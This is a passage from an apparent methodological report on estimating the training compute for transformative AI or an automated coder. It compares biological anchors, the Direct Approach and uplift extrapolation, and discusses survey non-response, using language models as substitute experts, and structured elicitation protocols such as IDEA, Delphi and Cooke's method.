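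Training may not need long horizons, however, because human feedback can reward a good decision long before its consequences arrive, and a model may be able to build a long plan from short steps of reasoning. OpenAI trained a system to play the video game Dota to a high standard with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty. Several researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next, which has a very short horizon, might account for most of the computation used in training.

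The average horizon is hard to estimate because it depends heavily on how the training data is divided among skills. Suppose a fraction *q* of the data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. Cotra found an average horizon of 4.4 years with *q* = 0.2 and 15 minutes with *q* = 0.8. Neither value of *q* seems absurd, but the required compute differs by the same factor as the horizons, about 150,000.

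Splitting the estimate into parts let Cotra test some of her assumptions against the AI of the day, which a direct estimate of the total would not have allowed. In 2020 no model could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. For a model that could, with a one-hour horizon, 10¹¹ FLOP per second and 3 × 10⁹ parameters, her formula gives a training requirement of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $200 million, so it was no surprise that nobody had trained one. (The calculation as printed has 10¹¹ parameters, which would give 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the stated result matches the smaller number.) Under the genome hypothesis, training would have cost only two or three million dollars, and Cotra took the lack of such a model as substantial evidence against that hypothesis.

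### Revisions and later assessments

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists the changes to her hardware estimates. The newest chips were two to three times as powerful as the one in her earlier estimate, large companies paid a third to half as much for them as she had assumed, and developers kept them busy about half the time instead of a third. Together these changes multiply the computation per dollar by roughly 6 to 14. She also became less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025.

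Of Cotra's inputs, her estimate of algorithmic progress has held up worst. Rose Hadshar, who compared Cotra's inputs with other forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes her as having done "very little research" on it. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, a reduction of 7 to 32 times in a decade. Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that the halving time had been about nine months, which would reduce the requirement about 10,000 times in a decade. Critics blame this error, which doesn't involve biology, for her late dates. Because Cotra had kept algorithmic progress separate from the 2020 requirement, others could replace the faulty part and keep the rest.

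The 2020 requirement is harder to assess because it is counterfactual. The AI Futures Project raises a more basic objection, even though its own model also uses effective compute. It increasingly doubts that a single amount of training compute determines what a model can do. Reinforcement learning and distillation have weakened that assumption since Cotra wrote.

### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, a way to estimate the requirement without biology. It estimates how much compute it would take to train a model whose writing nobody could tell from a person's. The argument is that if a model can produce text indistinguishable from the work of a scientist or programmer, it can do that work.

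The calculation needs three parameters: a scaling law, a length of text, and a number for how much slower human judges are than ideal ones. The scaling law predicts a model's loss, which measures how surprised it is, on average, by each token of human writing. Some surprise is unavoidable because people are unpredictable. Call the excess over that minimum *d*. An ideal judge, who knows exactly how likely the model and a person are to write each token, gains about *d* units of evidence per token. Moving from even odds to 90% confidence takes ln 9 ≈ 2.2 units, so

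tokens that a human judge needs ≈ *s* × 2.2 / *d*

where *s* is the human slowdown. If *d* is 0.01, an ideal judge needs about 220 tokens, and a human judge who is ten times slower needs about 2,200. The team chooses the length over which the model has to pass for human, solves for *d*, and uses the scaling law to find the compute that gets the loss that low.

The answer is extremely sensitive to the chosen length of text. Under DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla scaling law, excess loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.154, so passing for human over ten times as much text takes about three million times the compute. Halving the assumed slowdown of human judges raises the requirement about ninetyfold. The unavoidable part of the loss is also an estimate, and an error of 0.01 in it would be as large as *d* itself in the example.

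The method tends to give an upper bound because most work doesn't require perfect imitation. An automated coder doesn't have to reproduce a programmer's habits or typing errors. Developers can also train it directly on coding tasks, which may take much less compute than training it to imitate every kind of text. The estimate could still be too low if the scaling law breaks down at larger sizes, or if the text leaves out essential parts of the work, such as failed experiments and unwritten reasoning.

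The estimate relies on judgement about how long a text the model must be able to fake, how much slower human judges are, and how far the true requirement is likely to fall below the upper bound. Epoch AI's interactive version then adds forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms. Hadshar reports that its default inputs gave a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median date of 2036, though Epoch AI did not present these as its staff's overall views.

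### Anchoring on current AI systems

By 2026 AI could do enough programming for forecasters to extrapolate from that work. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate the effective compute needed for an automated coder in three ways, each using a different indicator: the time horizon of AI systems on coding tasks, the coding uplift that AI gives software engineers, and the revenue of the leading AI company. For time horizon and revenue, they decide what value the indicator would have when an automated coder arrives, estimate how the indicator grows with effective compute, and find the effective compute at which it reaches that value.

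The original model used only time horizon, which can be measured. But it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. If the horizon doubles every four months, requiring three years instead of one adds about six months to the forecast. Experts also disagree about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and the answer can change the forecast far more.

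Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google, that extrapolated time horizons greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks AI can do. If he is right, an automated coder would need a longer benchmark horizon than its job seems to require.

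The AI Futures Project found that annualized revenue at the leading developer has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In the project's model, the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. The forecaster still has to guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn, and a guess ten times higher adds 15 points, or about a year at the recent pace. Revenue also depends on profit margins and the share of its computing a company uses to serve customers, neither of which is good evidence of coding ability.

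Uplift works differently because the full model already predicts it. The model assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute. Unlike Kwa's curve, this one levels off above 100%, so AI can do every task with a finite amount of effective compute. Today's uplift and its growth rate each fix one feature of the curve. The forecaster can then read off how much effective compute an automated coder needs.

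Each of the three authors sets his own weights for the methods, and they give uplift the most weight. They think the value that corresponds to an automated coder is clearer for uplift than for time horizon or revenue, and that uplift minus one grows more steadily with effective compute than time horizon does.

### A simple uplift calculation

The authors also offer a shorter calculation that needs only three numbers. It assumes that uplift minus one, the extra speed that AI provides, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2× today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20× when the automated coder arrives. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

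Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters:

| Assumptions | Doublings | Months |
|---|---|---|
| 2× now, 20× needed, doubling every 5 months | 4.25 | 21 |
| 32× needed | 4.95 | 25 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 |
| 4× now | 2.66 | 13 |
| 1.2× now | 6.57 | 33 |

The best argument for the method is that the required uplift, the most hypothetical of the three numbers, has little effect on the estimate. Replacing 20× with the full model's median of 32× adds less than four months. Today's uplift matters much more, although it is a fact about the present. The 1.2× figure comes from the top of the range in a METR study that METR thinks was biased downward, and the 4× figure comes from a survey of Anthropic staff. A study team would therefore gain more from measuring current uplift properly than from asking experts about the required uplift.

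The 21 months can also give a rough estimate of the training required. If training compute grows 5× a year and better algorithms cut the required compute by 10× a year (Ho's best guess), effective compute grows 50× a year, or about 1,000-fold over the 21 months. With Ho's 80% interval for algorithms, 2× to 50× a year, the total increase ranges from about 60-fold to about 17,500-fold. The training requirement can therefore be very uncertain even when the date is fairly definite. The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't speed up its own development during those months.

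### Whether agreement between the methods helps

The three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods' errors were independent, but the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the methods share assumptions about how fast effective compute will grow. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors may have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results before choosing, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift values.

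The authors adjusted the model's results using their own judgment. Lifland made his forecast later to allow for unknown flaws in the model and for shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and cut the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier because of a separate comparison of events with a scenario he had helped write. After these adjustments, their median dates were January 2030, January 2029 and November 2027, respectively. They published the calculated and adjusted results side by side, so readers can see how much each forecaster's judgment changed the result.

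A single new measurement can also change the estimates of the parts. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

### When the parts and the total disagree

If the same people estimate both the parts and the total, a team can compare the two. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, made this possible for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on existential risk. They forecast several quantities close to the inputs of Cotra's model, and the institute later put the medians into it. The superforecasters' inputs differed from Cotra's as follows:

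| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for spending on the largest training run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With these inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance that the compute for transformative AI will be affordable by 2070. The superforecasters' inputs to the Direct Approach give 53%, according to Hadshar. But when asked directly in a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.75%. For the experts, the figures were 65% from the Direct Approach and 16% from the direct question.

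One explanation is that the superforecasters reject the models. The tournament had no question about the training requirement, so both calculations use the model builders' own distributions for it. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the institute infers from the forecasters' comments that they probably would not have accepted Cotra's assumptions.

The missing input matters a lot. The superforecasters' medians imply a largest training run of about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024. If hardware prices and spending keep changing at the same rates until 2070, the largest run would be about 2.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Without better algorithms, that run would exceed only the lifetime median in Cotra's table. Whether it would be enough depends on how much algorithms improve and which hypothesis is right. A superforecaster who favoured the long-horizon or evolution hypothesis could accept every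 other input and still give a low probability.

Some of the answers are also inconsistent. The superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The experts gave 16% and 10%. Any such growth by 2070 would also count as growth by 2100, so the second probability cannot be lower than the first. In the same survey, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least an even chance, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. These inconsistencies show that people had not thought their answers through, but they are too small to explain a gap between 3.75% and 35%.

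The questions also differ. Cotra's model calculates when the compute becomes affordable, while the survey defined transformative AI by economic growth that has actually happened. The superforecasters clearly thought this distinction mattered, because they gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance, compared with 3.75% for transformative AI. On a ratio scale, the step from 35% to 13% accounts for a little under half of the gap, and the step from 13% to 3.75% accounts for the rest. The second step probably reflects doubt that even very capable AI would make the economy grow so fast, which superforecasters also expressed in METR's pilot survey.

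Differences in the inputs seem less important. The tournament asked about retail chip prices, which are higher than large companies pay, and about efficiency at classifying images, which may improve faster than efficiency at general tasks. Adjusting the algorithm forecasts for this barely changed the output of Cotra's model. The institute gives 7% to 32% as a 90% interval for 2050. It calculated each end by setting all three inputs to an extreme quantile at once, which makes the interval too wide unless the inputs move together.

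The best explanation seems to be that the forecasters both rejected the models and had doubts about growth, though the data can't separate the two cleanly. The institute used group medians, which may not describe any one person's beliefs. A better test would run the model on each forecaster's own inputs and compare the output with that person's direct answer.

It would also ask how likely transformative AI is to follow in time once the compute is affordable. If transformative AI needs the compute in Cotra's model, its probability by 2070 is the chance that the compute is affordable multiplied by the chance that transformative AI then follows in time. To reconcile a 35% chance that the compute is affordable with a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, a superforecaster would have to put the chance that it follows at about 11%. With the Direct Approach in place of Cotra's model, that figure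 would be about 7%. By showing people this figure and asking whether they believe it, a team can find out who rejects the training requirement, who expects other obstacles, and who wants to change an answer.

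## Choosing the experts and handling non-response

An expert ideally needs three kinds of knowledge to estimate how much more training compute an automated coder would need than GPT-6.2 Astra used. People who have worked on large training runs know which methods keep working as models grow. People who measure capabilities know how far a benchmark score is from useful work. Practised forecasters can turn such knowledge into a probability distribution that isn't too narrow.

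Few people have all three, because each comes from a different job. Only a handful of companies do the largest training runs, and they are secretive. AI researchers seldom have their predictions scored, and Grace and colleagues say that, as far as they know, their own respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting. Most superforecasters earned their title by finishing a year of a geopolitical tournament in the top 2% for accuracy, which didn't require knowledge of neural networks.

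### Comparing the types of expert

| Type | Knowledge | Independence | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | Methods and benchmarks, but seldom the largest runs | Many employers, but they read the same papers | Often indirect, through grants or consulting |
| Laboratory staff | Large runs and unpublished results | Colleagues share data and an outlook, and may need permission to answer | Often direct, through salary and shares |
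| Superforecasters | Probabilities and past rates of change, but little about training | Outside the field, but dependent on its public sources | Usually little beyond the survey payment |
| Mixed panel | All of the above, spread over different people | Errors are more varied, unless members copy one another | Varies, so the team should report each group separately |

The choice of respondents may matter less than the table suggests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel. The panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. Superforecasters expected only slightly less progress than the experts.

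These results may not carry over to training requirements. LEAP's questions covered topics such as electricity use and the share of working hours in which people use AI, which outsiders can study from public data. Laboratory staff have a bigger advantage on questions about training. Each of LEAP's expert groups also had only 68 to 119 members, so the survey could easily miss a moderate difference. In METR's much smaller pilot survey, experts and superforecasters disagreed greatly about the effects of AI on society.

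Experts' forecasts can also vary with where they studied. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. Citation counts and time in the field made no significant difference. A team that recruits well-known experts without considering geography may therefore miss an important source of disagreement.

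A mixed panel seems best for estimating training requirements, provided the team doesn't treat every member as an expert on everything. If the team has split the estimate into parts, it can ask laboratory staff how well old methods scale and ask evaluators what score an automated coder would need. Superforecasters can then question the reasoning and the width of the ranges.

### A broad survey or a standing panel

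The AI Impacts team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. It received 2,778 responses, which is 15% of the working addresses but less than 13% of the names. This response was respectable, given that Grace and colleagues cite an analysis in which surveys sent to more than 20,000 people typically get about 10%.

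The team first tested payment by offering one pilot group $50, or an equal gift to charity, and another group nothing. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everybody. The invitations said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, which gave people with strong opinions less reason to opt in.

LEAP's organisers started from a list of 1,773 people whom policymakers might consult about AI, such as highly cited computer scientists, staff who had worked on leading models, and researchers at think tanks. Too few joined, so they extended the list to 4,013. Of these, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. Other routes, including recommendations from people already invited, brought the number of experts to 339. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

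| | AI Impacts survey, 2023 | LEAP, first three surveys, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts taking part | 2,778 | 339 |
| Share taking part | 15% of working addresses | About 7% of the extended list |
| Payment to experts | $50 | About $167 per survey, plus prizes for accuracy and good reasoning |
| Median time | About 16 minutes | 44 minutes per survey |
| Schedule | One survey of each sample | Monthly, for at least three years |

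The hourly pay is similar, roughly $190 for the survey and $230 for the panel before prizes, but the panel requires far more commitment. Its members answer only five or six questions each time and write down their reasons, so they have seven to nine minutes for each question. The full question about GPT-6.2 Astra needs that much attention. A panel can also show whether the same people change their minds, whereas a change between two separate surveys may only mean that different people replied.

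The number of experts completing LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds and by another 4% between the second and third. If the panel kept losing 4% a month and recruited no replacements, it would be about half its original size by the twelfth survey.

The broad survey's main advantage is its size. With thousands of respondents, a team can randomly assign different wordings and still have several hundred people in each group, as AI Impacts did. This quickly becomes impractical with 339 experts. A team with enough money could use a broad survey to measure how much the wording matters, then give the best version to a panel.

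### Four ways to be missing

An expert can be missing from a result for four quite different reasons, and each distorts it in its own way.

An expert may be missing from a survey because the team never invited them. An engineer who spent 2022 on a large training run and published nothing had no chance of taking part in the AI Impacts survey. A higher response rate would not have fixed this, because the engineer was not on the list of people invited. The result describes the people on that list, and we can't tell from the replies what others would have said.

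Non-response distorts the result if experts' reasons for not replying are related to the answers they would have given. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 people who had responded with 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, people with at least 1,000 citations 69%, women 66% and people in Asia 84%. In LEAP, staff of top AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who took part. Both studies therefore under-represented the people most likely to know about large training runs.

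Participants in the AI Impacts survey rarely skipped questions. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The most skipped question, which 90.3% answered, was about how many years it would take before AI could do the job of an AI researcher, a subject close to training requirements. If people skip a question because they feel unsure, those who answer are more confident than the whole group, and the combined distribution is too narrow. Showing a question to a random part of the sample doesn't have this effect. Only 774 people answered the question about automating every occupation, mainly because it was assigned this way.

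Some experts reply that the answer cannot be known. That is an opinion about the question, so a team that treats it as missing data loses a finding. Suppose 100 experts respond, 30 of them say that nobody can know the required factor, and 42 of the other 70 put it above 100. If the team excludes the 30, it could report that 60% of experts expect a factor above 100, although only 42% of those who responded said so. The safest course is to publish the share who say the answer cannot be known next to the distribution of estimates, separately from the share who answer "never".

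### What a 15% response can establish

Suppose a team invites 1,000 experts, 150 reply, and 60% of those say that an automated coder needs more than 100 times GPT-6.2 Astra's training compute. If *r* is the response rate, then

share among all invited = *r* × (share among repliers) + (1 − *r*) × (share among non-repliers)

Of the 1,000 experts invited, 150 replied, and 60% of those said "more than 100 times", which is 0.15 × 60% = 9% of everyone invited. The share among all those invited could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the other 850 would have given that answer, to 9% + 85% = 94%, if all of them would have. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the people who didn't reply.

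The distance between the bounds equals the share of people who didn't reply, so a bigger survey with the same response rate has bounds just as wide. With 2,778 replies, the usual margin of error around 60% is about two percentage points. But that margin only accounts for chance variation in a random sample, and people who choose to reply are not a random sample.

Non-response is an even bigger problem for medians. If fewer than half of the invited experts reply, the median for the whole group could be anywhere, so a statement such as "the median expert expects a factor of 300" is justified only if it refers to the experts who replied.

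The extremes are reached only if all 850 non-repliers would have given the same answer, which is implausible. A milder assumption gives a more useful range. If the share among non-repliers is within 20 points of the share among repliers, so between 40% and 80%, the overall figure lies between 43% and 77%.

The team can also reverse the calculation to find how different the non-respondents' answers would have to be to overturn the conclusion. In this example, the majority disappears if fewer than about 48% of non-respondents would have said "more than 100 times", which is only 12 points below the figure for those who replied. Readers can then judge whether a difference of that size is plausible, and here it clearly is.

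### Remedies and what they assume

The easiest check is to compare people who replied at once with people who replied only after several reminders. If the late repliers give higher factors, the team may suspect that those who never replied would have given higher ones still. This assumes that people who never reply are like late repliers, only more reluctant, which isn't true of an engineer whose employer forbids surveys. The comparison also needs enough time between early and late replies. The main AI Impacts survey closed nine days after the invitations went out, so even its last replies came fairly early.

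A panel allows a better version of this check, because the organisers can compare the first answers of those who dropped out with the first answers of those who stayed. They still have to assume that the two groups' opinions changed in similar ways afterwards.

Reweighting gives more influence to people from groups that replied less often. LEAP's organisers used raking, a standard method in opinion polling, which adjusts the weights for one trait after another until the sample roughly matches the original list on all of them. The traits included age, experience, continent, employment at a top AI laboratory, and ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing as much good as possible. Murphy and colleagues defined these ties broadly, counting anyone who worked on AI safety. People with such ties made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who took part.

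After reweighting, their share was 12%, while the share of people at top laboratories had risen from 8% to 16%. The main results hardly changed, which is good evidence that the imbalance in these particular traits had little effect on the forecasts. But the method assumes that non-respondents think like respondents with the same recorded traits, and nobody recorded whether people had seen unpublished results from large runs, the trait that matters most for estimating training requirements. Reweighting also doubled the influence of fewer than thirty people from top laboratories, who had to represent all of their colleagues on the list.

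Correcting for a known trait often changes the average answer little, even when people with that trait answer differently. Suppose half the researchers on the AI Impacts list were in Asia and responded at 84% of the average rate. They would make up 42% of the respondents. If they also gave dates 11 years earlier than everyone else, weighting them back up to 50% would move the average by less than a year. Unmeasured traits are a greater danger because they might be much more closely related to the answer.

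Grace and colleagues considered one such trait, interest in the subject. Only 7.6% of their respondents had thought "a great deal" about when human-level machines would arrive, so they concluded that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey. That seems right, but without the same figure for non-respondents, we can't tell whether interested people were more likely to reply.

A short follow-up can reduce the uncertainty about the experts who did not reply. The team picks some of them at random and asks them a single question, perhaps by telephone and for more money. In the example, suppose it contacts 100 of the 850 and 60 answer, of whom 27 say "more than 100 times". Between 27 and 67 of the 100 then hold that view, since anywhere from none to all of the other 40 could share it. Ignoring sampling error, the share among all 1,000 invited experts is between 32% and 66%, compared with 9% to 94%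 before. This range requires no assumption about the 40 who did not answer, but it assumes that a quick answer on the telephone means the same as a considered one in the full survey.

Asking people why they refused takes little of their time. Lack of time probably has little to do with someone's opinion of training requirements, but an employer's ban removes people with relevant knowledge, and experts who refuse because they think the question is meaningless belong with those who say the answer cannot be known. People may give a polite reason instead of the true one, but even rough counts would show whether the missing experts are mainly busy, forbidden to answer or unconvinced by the question.

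The team should plan these checks before it sends the first invitation, because it will have to record the date of each reply, keep a record of the traits of everyone it invited, and pay for the follow-up.

### Language models as substitute experts

Experts are so hard to recruit that some teams have tried replacing them with language models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains that few people know both AI and the field where it might do harm, and that estimating the numbers for one risk model can take them up to a month of part-time work. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine agreed to take part, and they covered only one of the study's nine attack scenarios.

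Like questions about training requirements, these questions concerned an AI that doesn't exist. The experts had to suppose that a certain benchmark task was the hardest an AI could do, then estimate quantities such as the chance that criminals with that AI would succeed at one step of an attack. To cover all nine scenarios, the team put such questions to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the model five invented profiles of security specialists with different backgrounds. For each profile, the model analysed the benchmark task, made an initial estimate, examined its uncertainty and gave a final answer. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

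On the scenario that the nine experts had also estimated, the model's probabilities were close to theirs. But for quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, its estimates of how much difference AI would make were often much smaller than the experts'. The gap in estimated total risk widened as the benchmark tasks got harder, and the model's estimates also showed less uncertainty than the experts', especially about very capable AI. These results are discouraging for using a model to estimate training requirements, since the required factor has no upper limit and concerns an AI more capable than any today.

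Disagreement with nine people doesn't prove the model wrong. One of them gave an estimate that was a third of the figure for attacks without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. In an earlier test, the model's estimates closely matched those of only one of two groups of human experts, so the result can depend heavily on whom the team recruits.

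In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) therefore began with questions that have known answers. They took three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one AI system's score at a time, and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the other scores. When GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 simulated the experts, the correlation between estimates and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for always guessing the average of the other systems' scores. But across the five language models tested, the ranges that the simulated experts gave as plausible contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

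They also compared simulated panels with three human ones, two on cybersecurity and one on how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level, and found that the two kinds agreed on most quantities. The largest differences were again in open-ended counts and long-range extrapolations, where every panel was least certain. The comparison is not fully independent, because Fritz also co-authored the nine-expert study, whose ransomware panel appears to be one of the three.

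Lorenz and Fritz treat these tests as conditions that any reliable estimator must meet, but meeting them doesn't prove that the estimates are right where nobody can check. There are good reasons to doubt language models' estimates of training requirements. When the researchers hid the names of the AI systems and benchmarks, the correlation within each type of task fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two. Revealing the systems' names brought most of the improvement, so the estimates depended heavily on what the models already knew about existing AI, and they have no such knowledge of an automated coder. On one benchmark, the estimates were furthest off for a system that beat every other system shown to the panel, and estimating a training requirement involves the same kind of extrapolation.

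The simulated experts are also less independent than five people would be. They share one model and its training data, so averaging their answers can't remove an error common to all of them. A model may repeat published forecasts from its training data, and a team that adds its answers to those of human experts would then count the same forecasts twice. A model also nearly always produces a number, which hides non-response without supplying the missing opinions.

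*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, lists elicitation and validation among the field's open questions. Until researchers settle them, language models' answers belong in a separate column, not in the human total.

Language models are already useful for testing a draft questionnaire. When the models' estimates differed systematically from those of the human ransomware panel, Lorenz and Fritz read the models' reasoning and traced the gap to an ambiguity in one question. They clarified the wording, ran it again, and got consistent estimates. A study team could test the question about GPT-6.2 Astra this way in an afternoon, before taking up the time of the few people who know about large training runs.

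## Running the elicitation

Most experts who take part will never have estimated a training requirement before. If the team just asks them as a group, they will shift their estimates towards the first number anyone mentions, junior members will defer to senior ones, and most of the ranges they give will be too narrow. Elicitation protocols are fixed sequences of steps meant to limit these errors.

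### A session in order

IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a protocol created to support biosecurity decisions in Australia. It is convenient to follow from start to finish because its developers have described every step. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues' *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* allows two weeks to four months for preparation, then two to six weeks to question one group on up to 20 or 30 quantities.

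The session opens with a briefing, by video call or in person. The team explains why it needs judgement instead of data, goes through the questions and clarifies any confusing wording. Many experts doubt that estimates based on judgement mean anything, and Hemming and colleagues advise the team to acknowledge this. Until they have submitted their first answers, participants may consult any source and anyone outside the group, but not one another.

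Practitioners disagree about how much evidence to give experts at this stage. Hemming and colleagues prefer to withhold background data until experts have given their first answers, because people anchor even on irrelevant figures. In their AI risk study, Murray and colleagues gave experts as much context as they could at the start, including past incident rates and similar cases. For training requirements, a compromise seems best. An expert who doesn't know how fast effective compute has been growing may guess badly, so measured growth rates and GPT-6.2 Astra's test results belong in the briefing. Other people's forecasts of the requirement can wait until everyone has answered once.

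Next, the experts answer practice questions. These can be about unrelated topics, such as the weather or share prices, as long as the team knows the answers or soon will. In a study of post-traumatic stress in children with burns, *Expert Elicitation for Latent Growth Curve Models*, the facilitators explained how to read a probability distribution and ran a complete example on an unrelated topic, using the same software, before they introduced the real question. A study of training requirements should include at least one practice question whose plausible answers span several orders of magnitude, because guessing tomorrow's temperature doesn't prepare experts to choose between 100 and 100,000.

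Each expert then writes down answers and reasons alone, because in a group a forceful or eminent colleague could set the range for everyone. The analyst checks the answers for mistakes, such as a lowest value typed into the box for the best guess, and asks the expert about anything odd. An easy mistake with training requirements is to enter 3, for "three orders of magnitude", when the form asks for the factor itself, which is 1,000.

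During the discussion, the team shows all the experts' answers on one graph, under codenames. The facilitator picks contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value so high or so low. The aim is to share evidence and find out whether the experts have read the question differently, and they don't have to agree.

Hemming and colleagues give an example in which experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one put it at 0.50 or less, but the other answer was so high that the average was 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their answers, including the one whose answer was so high, and the average fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14. The example supports using discussion but overstates its benefit. The median was at most 0.50 from the start, and most of the improvement in the average came from one person changing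 one answer.

Discussion can also make experts less certain. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts* reports a study of risks to New Zealand bays, in which experts gave estimates before and after a workshop. After the workshop, they agreed more and gave wider ranges. Wider ranges are an improvement if the earlier ones were too narrow, as experts' ranges usually are. However, a before-and-after comparison can't show whether the changes came from the discussion or from answering twice.

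The experts then revise their answers in private. The team sends everyone the individual and combined results for a last check, then publishes both.

### Where four protocols differ

IDEA is one of four well-known protocols. Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps the experts apart and anonymous throughout. The Sheffield framework, from statisticians at the University of Sheffield, brings the experts together to agree on one distribution. Roger Cooke's method usually involves interviewing each expert separately.

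| Step | Delphi | Sheffield | IDEA | Cooke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | Private, by questionnaire | Private, at or before a meeting | Private, usually remote | Private, with an interviewer |
| Contact between experts | Anonymous written summaries | Discussion led by a facilitator | One discussion, with answers under codenames | Usually none after the briefing |
| Revision | Private, over two or more rounds | By the group, together | Private, once | With the interviewer only |
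| Final result | Summary of the last round | One distribution that the group accepts | Formula applied to the second answers | Formula that gives more weight to experts who did well on seed questions |

Delphi is cheap, works with large panels and protects people who can't be seen to disagree with their employer. But experts may read in a written summary that somebody answered "10 million" and have no chance to ask why, so a misreading can survive every round. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that adding a single discussion to a standard Delphi process makes the answers more accurate.

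In the Sheffield framework, the group considers what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. The decision-maker gets one distribution and the agreed reasons for it. The experts can also look at the final curve and object to its shape. But a persuasive member can move the whole group, and the single curve doesn't show how far apart the members were, which readers need to know when experts disagree by a factor of 100.

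IDEA includes discussion but keeps the final answers private, so nobody has to give in publicly or defend an early position. It also has a decent record from a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence agencies that began in 2011, where its developers tested the full protocol. However, it requires two rounds of work from busy people, and some drop out after the first.

Cooke's interviews keep the experts' answers most independent. The interviewer can notice straight away when an expert has misunderstood a quantile, and can schedule each interview to suit the expert. But an expert may never hear the argument that would have changed their mind, and the interviewer's hints can influence the answers.

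The IDEA protocol seems the best default for estimating training requirements, because experts interpreting the question differently is a major risk and discussion is the easiest way to find those differences. Interviews suit laboratory staff who can't discuss large training runs in front of competitors.

### The four-step question

IDEA usually asks for a quantity in four steps. For the automated coder, they would be:

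1. What is the lowest factor that you find realistic?
2. What is the highest?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How sure are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true factor lies between your lowest and highest values?

Experts give their bounds first so that they consider what could make the answer extreme before they commit to a best guess. Asking for "realistic" bounds discourages useless limits such as one and infinity. The confidence scale starts at 50% because a lower figure would mean the expert thinks the truth is probably outside the range, which people rarely believe.

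The fourth step asks experts to state their own confidence in the range they gave, because people don't seem to take a fixed confidence level literally. A forum post co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern describes an experiment in which participants gave ten 90% intervals and then estimated how many were right. The average answer was six, so they had apparently given ranges that felt about right and ignored the 90% figure. Asking afterwards at least produces a confidence level that matches the range the expert had in mind.

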